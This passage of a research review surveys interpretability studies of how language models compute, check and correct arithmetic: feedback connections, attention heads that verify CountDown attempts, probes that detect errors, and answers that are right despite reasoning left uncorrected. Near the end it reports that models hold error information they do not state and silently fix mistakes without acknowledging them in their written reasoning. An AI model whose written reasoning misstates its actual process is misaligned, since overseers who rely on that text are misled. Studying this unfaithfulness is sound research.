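| Destination | same token, earlier layer | next token, earlier layer |
| Effect on the old vector | replaces it | adds to it |
| Choice of layers | best pair for each question | one pair for each model |
| What the earlier layers provide | stored facts | a comparison of numbers |

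Using a single pair of layers makes the arithmetic result less likely to be due to chance, although the paper does not explain how the researchers chose the pair. The reason for the delay also differs. The model retrieves "Yoko Ono" too late because the second lookup depends on the first. The consistency heads do not need the computed sum, because they compare two written numbers.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) complicates the account of factual recall by examining questions with up to four steps. In the four-step questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly, the final answer was first readable around layer 4 on average, while the first intermediate entity was not readable until around layer 6. The paper found no such reversal in two-step questions, so it does not directly contradict Biran and colleagues. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related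 entities at once and later attention layers select among them. The architecture determines which layers can read a result, but it does not require intermediate results to appear in logical order.

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) describes a different difficulty. The study gave Llama2-7B prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". Of 568 questions about people, the model answered 52.3% correctly and in another 42.4% gave the intermediate person, here Mozart's mother. In the wrong cases, it picked up information about the mother around layer 28 of 32. This activated some knowledge of her spouse in the remaining layers, but it strengthened the mother's own name even more. Yu and colleagues therefore agree only partly that the model hops too late, because in their account the intermediate person's name also outweighs the right answer. The same could happen in a late check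 of Jane's sum, if a signal from the computed 13 had to compete with a strong "valid" signal from the matching numbers.

### Building the connection into the model

Yu and colleagues also built a way for lower layers to read higher ones. Their back attention takes its queries from a lower layer and its keys and values from higher layers:

$$B = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_{\text{low}} W_Q \,(h_{\text{high}} W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) h_{\text{high}} W_V W_O$$

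The model processes the text normally, then adds $B$ to the lower layer and runs again from there. Training determines which positions and layers the model reads from, unlike in the intervention on Jane's apples.

In a test on sums of two or three numbers, a one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy. Back attention raised this to 93.8%, slightly above the 92.5% of a two-layer transformer. In Llama-7B, adding back attention at layer 6 and training it on sums of three numbers raised accuracy from 67.1% to 93.2%. Adding it at higher layers helped less. However, the 67.1% appears to be the original model's score without training on the task, so the gain reflects both access to later layers and practice on these sums.

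*Turbo Connection* (Tang and Lu, 2026) made a fairer comparison, using a method it presents as building on back-patching. In its basic form, the method sends vectors from higher layers at one token to lower layers at the next, the same route that Bertolazzi and colleagues used for the 3. Tang and Lu fine-tuned models with and without these connections on the same data, with similar numbers of trained parameters. On arithmetic expressions with up to 30 numbers, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 45.8% in Qwen-3-1.7B and from 48.3% to 51.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. These gains are much smaller than those for back attention, but the tasks also differ. Passing back only the model's predicted next-token distribution, as one vector, did not help with arithmetic in Llama-3.2-1B.

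These experiments measure whether models compute correct answers, not whether they validate them. Tang and Lu come closest to testing validation. They gave models generated solutions, some flawed, and trained the models to predict the correct final answer. On one collection of maths problems, the connections raised accuracy from 31.0% to 34.0%. Tang and Lu suggest that the connections help the model verify steps and correct errors, but a model could also improve on this task by calculating better, without noticing any mistake in the solution.

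Other groups now include such feedback during pretraining, the main phase of learning from large amounts of text. Tirosh and colleagues trained models with up to 1 billion parameters that feed their predicted next-token distribution back into the input. The largest gains were on procedural tasks such as arithmetic with several operands. Wang and colleagues feed back the final layer's vector instead. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) argues that the final layer may not be the best source, because intermediate layers contain useful information that it does not pass on. *T^2MLR* (2026) connects a middle layer to an earlier middle layer at the next token. Bertolazzi and colleagues also copied from below the final layer in all four models.

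For Jane's solution, it matters whether the feedback also runs while the model reads the prompt. In the simplest version of Wang and colleagues' method, the feedback starts only when the model generates text. The verdict is the first word it generates, so the early layers would still have no access to the 13 at "5 + 8 =". Wang and colleagues also allow a second pass through the prompt, in which each position receives the final-layer vector from the position before it. In that pass, the prediction of a 3 would reach the bottom layer at the written 6, early enough for the middle layers to compare the two.

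## How a reasoning model checks its attempts against a stated target

Feedback connections let early layers use a number that later layers computed. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, gets a similar effect without changing the architecture, because every number it writes goes back into the first layer as a token. A reasoning model's checking is easiest to study when the prompt already contains the correct number and the model only has to compare its result with it.

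### The CountDown task

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on one such task, CountDown. The prompt gives three or four numbers and a target, and the model has to reach the target with basic arithmetic, using each number at most once. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers with 16 heads each, and trained it with reinforcement learning, following the method that the company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer and, separately, for putting its reasoning in the required format.

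After training, the model solved every problem in the same way. It wrote one attempt after another and marked each as "(this works)" or, for a target of 28, "(not 28)". This uniformity is convenient because the researchers always know at which token the model is about to give its verdict. These are its attempts for the numbers 20, 14 and 40 with the target 28:

| Attempt | Result the model wrote | Correct result | Verdict |
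|---|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | 6 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | 28 | this works |

The first attempt contains a mistake, since the model wrote 10 for 40 − 14. The verdict is still right, because neither −10 nor 6 is the target. In another of the paper's examples, the same kind of mistake makes the model reject a correct solution. The numbers are 3, 87 and 38, and the target is 46. The model begins with 87 − 38 − 3, which equals 46, but it works out 87 − 38 as 116, arrives at 113 and rejects the attempt. The model compares 113 with 46 correctly, but that comparison doesn't test the arithmetic that produced 113.

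### MLP vectors that promote "success"

Lee and colleagues first looked for the components that produce the verdict. They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict whether the model had just found a solution, and the probes were mostly above 90% accurate after the first few layers. Each probe provides two directions in the residual stream, one for solved and one for unsolved, which they used to search the MLPs.

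The output of an MLP in this model is a weighted sum of fixed vectors $v_j$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j m_j\, v_j, \qquad m_j = \sigma(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

Each neuron $j$ applies two sets of weights, $g_j$ and $u_j$, to the residual stream $x$, and the product of the two results determines how much of $v_j$ the MLP writes. The function $\sigma$ acts roughly as a gate that passes positive values and reduces negative ones to almost nothing.

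In each layer, Lee and colleagues selected the 50 vectors most similar to the "solved" direction and the 50 most similar to the "unsolved" one. Across all layers, these make up 0.9% of such vectors in the model. They then used the unembedding to find which words each vector promotes. In the second half of the model, many of the results are easy to interpret. One vector in layer 29 promotes "yes" and "exactly", and one in layer 26 promotes Chinese words for "failed" and "not enough". The vectors for success tend to promote English words, while those for failure tend to promote Chinese words.

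Adding a probe direction to the residual stream can change whether the model labels an attempt as correct. When the researchers added the "solved" direction in layers 24 to 36, the model wrote that 52 was the solution to the problem, whose target was 46. They give only a few such examples and no success rate. In one, the model first labeled a wrong attempt as correct, then went back to searching and wrote "No luck".

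A direction that changes the verdict does not necessarily improve the reasoning. *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 3-million-parameter model trained from scratch on a version of CountDown in which the model explicitly marks each return to an earlier state. Probes could predict whether an attempt would end in a correct answer, and by the end of the reasoning they ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. The researchers then steered the model with directions from three methods, including one that directly optimised for correct answers, but none consistently improved its reasoning. The two studies are compatible because making a model declare success is much easier than making it find a solution.

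### Attention heads that read the target

The late vectors can promote "success" only if something has compared the attempt with the target. The target is in the prompt, so attention heads have to bring information about it to the position of the verdict. Lee and colleagues looked for heads that give at least 10% of their attention to the target number when the model has just reached it, and found 33 among the model's 576 heads. All but one are in layer 22 or below. The paper calls them previous-token heads, because they attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. (Elsewhere, this name usually means heads that attend to the token directly before the current one.)

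To find the most important of these heads, the researchers scored how strongly each one would activate the "success" vectors:

$$\text{score}(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\!\left(g_i W_O W_V\right) \cdot \left(u_i W_O W_V\right)$$

The matrix $W_O W_V$ describes what head $A$ copies, and neuron $i$ reads the residual stream through the weights $g_i$ and $u_i$. The score is high when the head's output matches what both sets of weights respond to.

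Suppose each product has only two entries. For one head, the first product is (2, −1) and the second is (1.5, 0.5). The function $\sigma$ turns the first into about (1.76, −0.27), so the score is 1.76 × 1.5 − 0.27 × 0.5, or about 2.5. For another head, the first product is (−2, 1) and the second is again (1.5, 0.5). Its score is almost 0, because $\sigma$ shrinks the −2 to about −0.24 and the two terms of the sum nearly cancel.

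The rule uses only the model's weights, so it doesn't require running the model on any prompts. It also ignores everything that happens between the head and the MLP, including the effects of other heads. The researchers therefore used it only to rank the heads, which they then disabled one by one in order of score until the model no longer accepted correct solutions. With $N = 200$, they had to disable three heads, 10, 11 and 14, all in layer 17.

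### Turning the components off

The main test used 300 problems that the model had originally solved and marked as solved. Whenever the model was about to give a verdict, the researchers turned off some of its components and counted how often it failed to accept a correct solution within the next 100 tokens.

| Components turned off | Share of all such components | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 "success" vectors per layer, layers 18 to 36 | 0.45% of MLP vectors | "this" becomes less likely but usually remains the top choice |
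| the same, plus 50 "failure" vectors per layer | 0.9% of MLP vectors | stronger than removing the "success" vectors alone |
| 25 heads that read the target | 4.3% of heads | the model rejects nearly all correct solutions |
| 3 heads in layer 17 | 0.5% of heads | the model rejects nearly all correct solutions |

Without the "success" vectors, the probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to 0.70 according to the paper's text, or to 0.54 according to a caption. The model still accepted most solutions, so these vectors strengthen the verdict but do not produce it alone. Removing the "failure" vectors as well makes the model accept fewer correct solutions. Lee and colleagues explain this by the shape of $\sigma$, which gives inactive neurons a small negative value instead of zero. A "failure" vector with a negative weight points the opposite way, which slightly supports success.

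Turning off the three heads also reduced the activations of most "success" vectors to near zero or below, which shows that these late vectors depend on the heads. The researchers conclude that the heads are a necessary part of the checking mechanism, though not the whole circuit.

The count of three heads depends on the method. With $N$ set to 50, 100 or 300, the same procedure produced sets of 15, 6 and 12 heads (counting the heads the paper lists). Three other ways of ranking the heads gave sets of 8, 17 and 17. Head 14 of layer 17 is in all seven sets, and heads 10 and 11 are in six each. These three are probably important however the heads are ranked, but other combinations can also disable the check.

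Turning off the heads sometimes worked only partially. In one case, the model wrote "68 - 11 + 5 = 62 (not 62)" and then gave 68 − 11 + 5 as its answer. The intervention changed the verdict, but the model still found the right solution, perhaps by rereading the numbers at a later token.

The ablation shows that the model needs these heads to accept a correct solution. All 300 cases were correct solutions, so the test doesn't show whether the model also needs the heads to reject wrong ones. Most attempts in CountDown fail, and a model that could no longer read the target might default to "not". It is also unclear whether the heads make the comparison themselves or only pass the target to an MLP that does. The same question remains open for the consistency heads.

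### The base model and a larger reasoning model

Lee and colleagues found similar components in Qwen2.5-3B before its reinforcement learning, although disabling them had weaker effects. Training on CountDown therefore seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. Sun, Dong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about mathematical reasoning in general in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*. They report that the structure of the internal states already exists in base models, and that training mainly makes the model reach the end of its reasoning sooner.

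The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. They found its "success" vectors by translating the probe direction from the small model with a linear map between the two models' token embeddings. The vectors promote similar words, but disabling the heads had a weaker, often partial effect. The model often rejected a correct attempt, wrote "Wait" and corrected itself.

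This result depends on how the researchers chose the heads. They disabled every head that gave at least 5% of its attention to the target. With a threshold of 10%, the intervention succeeded completely in only 0.4% of cases and partially in 25%. With 2.5%, it disabled so many heads that the model more often stopped following the format. The larger model probably spreads the comparison over many heads with weak attention to the target, so disabling a few of them is not enough.

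Writing "Wait" gives a model more tokens, and at each one its attention heads can read the attempt and the target again, but something has to trigger the "Wait". *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four models with ordinary instruction training, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. When the experimenters inserted expressions of uncertainty, these steered the models away from wrong paths. The models' main weakness was noticing errors, but they also solved fewer than 40% of the problems when the experimenters had located the error for them.

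### Checking without a stated target

Lee and colleagues distinguish context-based verification, in which the model compares its result with something in the prompt, from prior-based verification, which requires general knowledge. They studied only the first. They speculate that similar components also serve prior-based verification, but say it is less obvious where to find them.

Jane's solution is the difficult case because the prompt contains no target for 5 + 8, so the model has to supply the 13 itself. The small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested use a context-based check instead.

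Written reasoning can turn the second kind of check into the first. Suppose the model may write before it gives its verdict on "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples":

1. It writes "5 + 8 =" and computes 13 in its upper layers.
2. It writes 13 into the text.
3. At a later token, a head in a middle layer compares this 13 with the 16 in Jane's solution.
4. The layers above turn the mismatch into "invalid".

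| Situation | Number to check | Number to compare it with | Source of the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountDown | result of the attempt | target | prompt |
| Jane's solution, immediate verdict | 16 | 16 | the solution itself |
| Jane's solution, sum written out first | 16 | 13 | the model's own text |

The 13 then no longer has to pass from a high layer to a lower one inside the network. Other experiments support the individual steps, since small models can compute the sum and their attention heads can compare written numbers. The claim that these steps work together in this way is an inference, because none of these studies traced a model that recomputes Jane's sum and then compares the two results.

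This check can fail in two obvious ways. First, the model may repeat the 16 it has just read in "5 + 8 = 16" instead of computing the sum. The perfect scores on completing these sums do not rule this out, because the prompts in that test did not contain a wrong result. Second, the model may compare the wrong numbers. The text now contains 16 twice and 13 once, and an attention head that matches the two 16s would still support "valid". *Variation in Verification* (2025) includes a prompt that explicitly instructs the model to solve the problem first and then use its own solution as the reference.

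### When a model computes the numbers it writes

This route depends on the model using what it writes. A model could instead work out the answer while reading the problem and write the steps only because the format requires them. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on chains of small sums. CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and the model writes B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + 5 and A = 6, along with some lines that repeat the problem.

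They trained linear probes to read the values of A and B at every token and layer in nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. The sums in the test set did not appear in the training set, so the probes could not memorise them. The table gives the best probe accuracy at any token and layer, before and after the written reasoning starts, as a range across the nine models.

| Value | Best accuracy before the reasoning | Best accuracy during the reasoning |
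|---|---|---|
| B, which needs one sum | 28.9–67.4% | 95.4–100% |
| A, which needs two sums | 17.8–26.0% | 93.2–100% |

Before the reasoning, probes for A scored exactly 17.8% on five of the models, which is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit. Probes found some information about B at this stage, but far less than later. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe for B first passed 90% one token before the model wrote the 5. This agrees with the studies of single sums, which also found the result at the position directly before the answer. Qwen2.5-7B never clearly represented the result of an extra sum that the answer did not require, and the best probe for it reached only 44%.

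Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching on Qwen2.5-7B to find which of these states the answer depends on. In four neighbouring layers at a time, they replaced the states of one equation with those from a different problem. Patching the written reasoning could change the final answer, while patching the problem statement had little effect.

The model could get the 5 in "A = 1 + 5" by reading the line "B = 5" or by adding 2 and 3 again. Patching "B = 5" changed the number, but patching the earlier "B = 2 + 3" did not. The researchers conclude that the model probably reads the written result rather than recomputing it.

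This finding supports the route through written text, because it shows a later step using a number the model wrote earlier. It also means that writing out steps does not check them. If the model had written "B = 6" by mistake, it would presumably have used the 6 in the next line. To detect the error, it would have to write the sum again and compare the results.

The researchers call the written reasoning faithful to the answer only in their controlled setting, where the models saw three worked examples in the required format and the task was hard to solve without intermediate steps. Qwen2.5-7B was 99.5% accurate when it first wrote the value of B, but 77.8% accurate when it had to answer immediately. In other settings, the text can be a less reliable record. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that R1 models often reach the right answer after an inserted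 error that they never correct in writing.

### Two results that disagree

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) give a longer example in *Thought Anchors*, a study of which sentences in a model's reasoning influence the rest. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the same general reasoning model that Lee and colleagues used. In their case study, the model has to work out how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has.

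Its first answer is 20, because the number has five digits and each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits. This is wrong, since the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The model then decides to check its answer by converting the number to decimal:

$$6 \times \left(16^4 + 16^3 + 16^2 + 16 + 1\right) = 419{,}430$$

The number 419,430 lies between $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ and $2^{19} = 524{,}288$, so it has 19 bits. The model writes that this differs from its earlier count of 20, repeats the conversion, gets 419,430 again and writes that leading zeros might explain the difference. It expresses doubt for several more sentences before settling on 19.

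The model produces both numbers itself, by different methods, and their disagreement prompts the correction. This is not a check against a stated target, because the number 19 is not in the prompt. The choice of method seems to matter. Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue 100 times from each sentence and found that its chance of a correct answer rose sharply when it proposed the conversion to decimal. Of the five alternatives they list that the model produced at this point, the two that led to a correct answer begin by converting the number as a whole or step by step. Two of the other three start with its first digits or the first digit alone.

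To trace the connections between sentences, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later one. The decision to check the first answer strongly affected the sentence that states the new result of 19 bits and the later explanation about leading zeros. The sentence that first states 419,430 strongly affected the one that confirms the repeated conversion. This last connection resembles the comparison in Jane's problem, because the model has written the same quantity twice and checks whether the two numbers match.

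The researchers acknowledge that blocking a sentence in every layer and head puts the model in a state it never encounters normally. Blocking can also miss a connection when the information appears more than once. By the time the model states the new result of 19 bits, it has already written "20 bits" in three sentences, so it can still read the number when one of them is blocked. The experiment does not identify the heads that compare 19 with 20, and the researchers say that they did not formally examine error correction. For this problem, the experiment shows that later sentences depend on earlier ones. A natural reading of the text is that comparing the two written results triggers the correction, but nobody tested this by changing the 20 to 19 and checking whether the model still went back.

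These models have attention heads that could carry such information. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) describes heads in three distilled R1 models whose attention moves along the written reasoning as the model produces its answer. The study shows this mainly through attention patterns, so it is still unclear what the heads contribute to the answer.

### When written checks improve the answer

Experiments that change the checks provide stronger causal evidence. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* (2026) studied gpt-oss 20b and 120b on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Both models solve about 95% of the problems. Correcting wrong checks in the models' written reasoning affected the accuracy of the final solution, as did corrupting right ones. These models are much larger than the ones in the circuit studies, but the task is not arithmetic.

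Most checks probably have little effect on the final answer. In the problems that Bogdan and colleagues studied, sentences in which the model verifies earlier steps influenced the answer less than sentences in which it plans or expresses doubt. One would expect this if most of the steps it verifies are already correct.

Whether checking helps at all depends on how often the check is wrong. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove that it guarantees an improvement if the errors of the check stay within certain bounds. A simplified case shows why. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability $p$, the check accepts correct attempts with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, and the model tries again, independently, until the check accepts. The probability that the accepted answer is correct is then

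$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)\,b}$$

With $p = 0.6$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, accuracy rises from 60% to 87%. Even a mediocre check raises accuracy above $p$ if it accepts correct attempts more often than wrong ones ($a > b$). If $a$ and $b$ are equal, accuracy stays at 60% however many attempts the model makes. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B comes close to this case on consistent errors.

Training can increase the difference between $a$ and $b$, even in small models. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to judge their own solutions. The models became much more accurate at this and also better at judging other models' solutions. In a test of detecting and correcting errors during their reasoning, they did significantly better than models trained only to produce solutions.

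## Internal signs of an arithmetic error and whether the model acts on them

Several studies have examined whether an observer can recognise a wrong answer from a language model's activations, and whether the model itself uses the same information. The answers to these two questions can differ, since probes could read the 13 in the upper layers of models that accepted Jane's solution.

### Reading the model's digit and the correct one

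In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan studied the mistakes that Gemma 2 2B makes in three-digit addition. This Google model has 26 layers and writes numbers one digit at a time. It got only 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these errors. The model writes the hundreds digit first, so the researchers trained probes to predict that digit from the residual stream at the equals sign.

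In the upper layers, the vectors for different digits lie roughly on a circle, so one of the probes measures an angle. Its two weight vectors, $w_1$ and $w_2$, turn the residual stream $x$ into a point in a plane, and the angle of that point gives the digit:

$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\left(w_1^{\top}x,\ w_2^{\top}x\right), \qquad \hat{y} = \theta \cdot \frac{10}{2\pi}$$

Each digit covers 36° of the circle. If the two products are 0.95 and −0.31, the angle is 108° and the probe outputs 3. A linear probe that outputs a single number failed on the same vectors because digits arranged in a circle don't fall in order along a straight line.

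The researchers collected 800 sums, with right and wrong answers in roughly equal numbers, and kept 30% for testing. In the last layers, the circular probe was about 92% accurate at predicting the digit the model was about to write. When they trained it to predict the correct digit instead, it was more than 90% accurate. Two other, more flexible types of probe did about as well.

When the model gets a sum right, its digit and the correct digit are the same. With an even split of right and wrong sums, a probe for the correct digit could therefore score 50% just by reading the model's own answer. An accuracy of 90% means that the probe also found the correct digit in at least 80% of the sums the model got wrong. An observer can therefore read both the model's digit and the correct one from the same vector.

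This suggests a simple error detector that flags an answer when the probe for the model's digit and the probe for the correct digit disagree. The researchers tested this and four other designs, including a single classifier trained directly on right and wrong answers. Most exceeded 90% accuracy in the last layers, and some came close to 95%. The results were similar for Phi-3-Mini, one of the models that accept many consistent errors.

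All of these detectors use the model's internal state at the equals sign, before the model has written any digit of the result. They predict a mistake the model is about to make, whereas the model did not generate the wrong number in Jane's solution.

The probes might also have learned to add. To test this, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan trained other probes to read the digits of the operands at layer 5, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. They argue that a probe that could add should succeed at that layer, but the probes for the sum succeed only in much later layers. This makes it unlikely that the probes do all of the addition. They could still do some of it, because later layers may convert the operands into a form that is easier to add. The researchers think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result. The digit consistency check in *The Shape of Addition* also used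 such information.

### From a warning to a correction

The detectors also worked on sums inside word problems. Gemma was given addition-only problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, and told to write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums classified about 85% of these steps correctly. When the model reasoned in ordinary sentences, the best detector reached 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

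When the detector flagged a step, the researchers then added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the calculation. Of 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were right. The two best messages led the model to correct 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and keep all 22 right ones. When a message asked for a step-by-step calculation, the model corrected only 11 wrong steps.

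Telling this model where the mistake is therefore helps very little. Its second attempt uses the same weights and operands, so whatever caused the first error will often cause another. A probe can usually read the correct digit from the activations, but a message that the step is wrong does not make the model write that digit.

The detectors would also raise many false alarms in normal use, because the test data contained far more errors than the model usually makes. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of wrong sums and 90% of right ones. Gemma makes about 104 errors in 10,000 sums. The detector would flag about 94 of them, along with about 990 correct sums, so fewer than one in ten warnings would be correct. In the word problems, 5.9% of the correctly formatted steps were wrong, so about a quarter of the warnings from a detector with 85% accuracy would be correct. False alarms do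 little harm if the model keeps its correct answers when asked to redo them, as Gemma did, but each one requires an extra calculation.

### Knowing when to stop

Reasoning models often write several answers before they settle on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could identify which of these intermediate answers were correct. They used five distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B, and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The probes' AUROC was generally above 0.7, and it exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter R1 model on competition problems. The signal was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained for long reasoning.

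The researchers then stopped an 8-billion-parameter R1 model as soon as the probe's confidence in an answer reached a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With 0.85, accuracy was 88.2% and the model wrote about 24% fewer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has information about correctness that it does not fully use. The evidence is convincing for the decision to stop, since the model normally keeps writing after the probe is confident. It is weaker for correcting errors, because accuracy did not rise above its original level at either threshold.

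### A signal that did not improve the answers

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to use such a signal to improve a model's answers. They trained a linear probe on the last token of a model's worked solutions to 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems. On 200 other problems that Qwen2.5-3B had attempted, the probe separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

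After the first step of a solution, the probe already reached 0.79, while a classifier that used only the words in that step reached 0.59. The researchers describe this as the model concealing what it knows. But their classifier uses word frequencies and cannot follow the mathematics, so a careful reader might find more in the same text.

The 0.95 is also the best result on new problems, where the other probes scored 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter R1 model. The probe for Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.977, but in cross-validation on the 100 training problems, which the researchers also used to choose the best layer. The Qwen2.5-1.5B probe's score fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.72 on new problems. Even the Qwen2.5-3B probe scored only 0.80 on a smaller set of 89 problems.

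Yuan and colleagues then tried four kinds of intervention in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The patching tests used only problems that the model solved some of the time, so their starting accuracies differ from those of the other tests.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steer against the error direction, best setting | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Choose among 12 attempts by probe score | 62% (random choice 56%, majority vote 75%) | 70% (random choice 72%, majority vote 75%) |
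| Have the model revise every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Have it revise only the wrong answers | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Patch in activations from a correct attempt | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Subtract the error direction in the patching test | 65% → 65% | 33% → 47% |

For the steering, they took the probe's weight vector, scaled it to length one ($\hat{w}$), and changed the residual stream $h$ to

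$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the error direction completely. With $\alpha = 8$, it reverses the direction and makes it seven times as large, which lowered the smaller model's score by six percentage points and gave the larger model its best result.

The researchers conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". An observer can read it, but changing it does not redirect the reasoning.

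### What the failed interventions establish

The most revealing test used the probe to choose among 12 attempts at each problem. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of the problems in the smaller model and 91% in the larger one. A probe that could tell right from wrong attempts at the same problem with an AUROC of 0.95 should have picked a correct attempt almost that often, but the probe's choices were barely better than random in one model and slightly worse than random in the other.

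A likely explanation is that the probe mainly detects how hard a problem is. Difficulty is enough to give a high AUROC on a mixed set of problems, because the model gets most of the hard ones wrong. But it doesn't help in choosing among attempts at a single problem, because they are all equally difficult. This explanation would also account for the signal being present after the first step, before the model has made a visible mistake.

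Yuan and colleagues tested whether problem difficulty explains the error score by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average score was 0.28 for right attempts and 0.48 for wrong ones, so difficulty does not fully explain it. But only 13 to 24 problems per model had both kinds of attempt. The difference almost disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, and in the R1 model, right attempts had a slightly higher average score than wrong ones.

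The models also had trouble repairing errors, which is a separate obstacle from detecting them. In the revision test, accuracy rose by only one percentage point even when the researchers had the models revise exactly the answers that were wrong, so a perfect error signal would have helped little with this method. Similarly, Gemma corrected few of its sums after a warning.

The patching test cannot show that the error signal has no causal role, because it copies whole vectors from one written solution into another that has different words at the same positions. The circuit studies avoided this problem by using prompts that differed in a single token. In the smaller model, mixing the two vectors in equal parts reduced accuracy to 0%, which the researchers attribute to the mismatch between the copied vectors and their surroundings. Copying vectors this way therefore lowers accuracy whatever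 the error signal does.

Subtracting just the error direction is a more precise change, and it raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages, like the others reported for this model in the patching test, are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, in which case the number of correct answers would have risen from 5 to 7. That is too few problems to show whether the intervention works.

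### Correct answers after uncorrected errors

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Phan and colleagues inserted arithmetic mistakes at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested three distilled R1 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B. All four write their reasoning in a separate thinking section before giving an answer, usually with a short explanation.

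In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text has her using 3 + 4 = 6 eggs. The 32-billion-parameter model continued from there and calculated that she sells 10 eggs for $20. Then, in its answer, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and got the correct $18 without mentioning the earlier mistake.

On GSM8K, the R1 models left the mistake in their reasoning but still gave a correct answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected it explicitly, during the reasoning, in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B made explicit corrections in 43% of cases and silent ones, where only the final answer was right, in 20%. Phan and colleagues attribute the silent corrections to a hidden ability to detect errors.

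Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, had already found silent corrections in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They changed a number in a model's own correct reasoning, let the model continue, and checked by hand whether it acknowledged the error.

### Detecting the error or solving the problem again

The R1 model's answer about the ducks does not require it to detect an error. When it writes "3 + 4 =" for the second time, it can compute 7 as it would in any other text. A model that ignored its earlier reasoning and solved the problem again would write the same answer.

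Phan and colleagues test this explanation with several variants. The table gives the share of silent corrections on GSM8K for two of the models.

| Variant | R1, 8 billion | R1, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 55% | 74% |
| Thinking ends right after the inserted mistake | 67% | 80% |
| Question removed, only the wrong reasoning remains | 41% | 67% |
| Answer has to begin with "Based on my thinking above," | 32% | 63% |
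| "Wait" added after the inserted mistake | 22% | 30% |

The R1 models still silently corrected about 70% of the inserted mistakes when the problems were rewritten with new numbers and contexts, so they could not simply have memorised the answers.

The other controls do not settle the main question, because the model could still be solving the problem again. Removing the problem's text shows that the models do not need it, but the wrong reasoning still includes the facts that Janet eats 3 eggs and uses 4 more. In the published example, the model takes these numbers from the reasoning and repeats the whole calculation. The required opening, "Based on my thinking above," does not prevent this. The result for thinking that ends right after the mistake also fits this explanation well, since the model then has to do the rest of the calculation in its answer.

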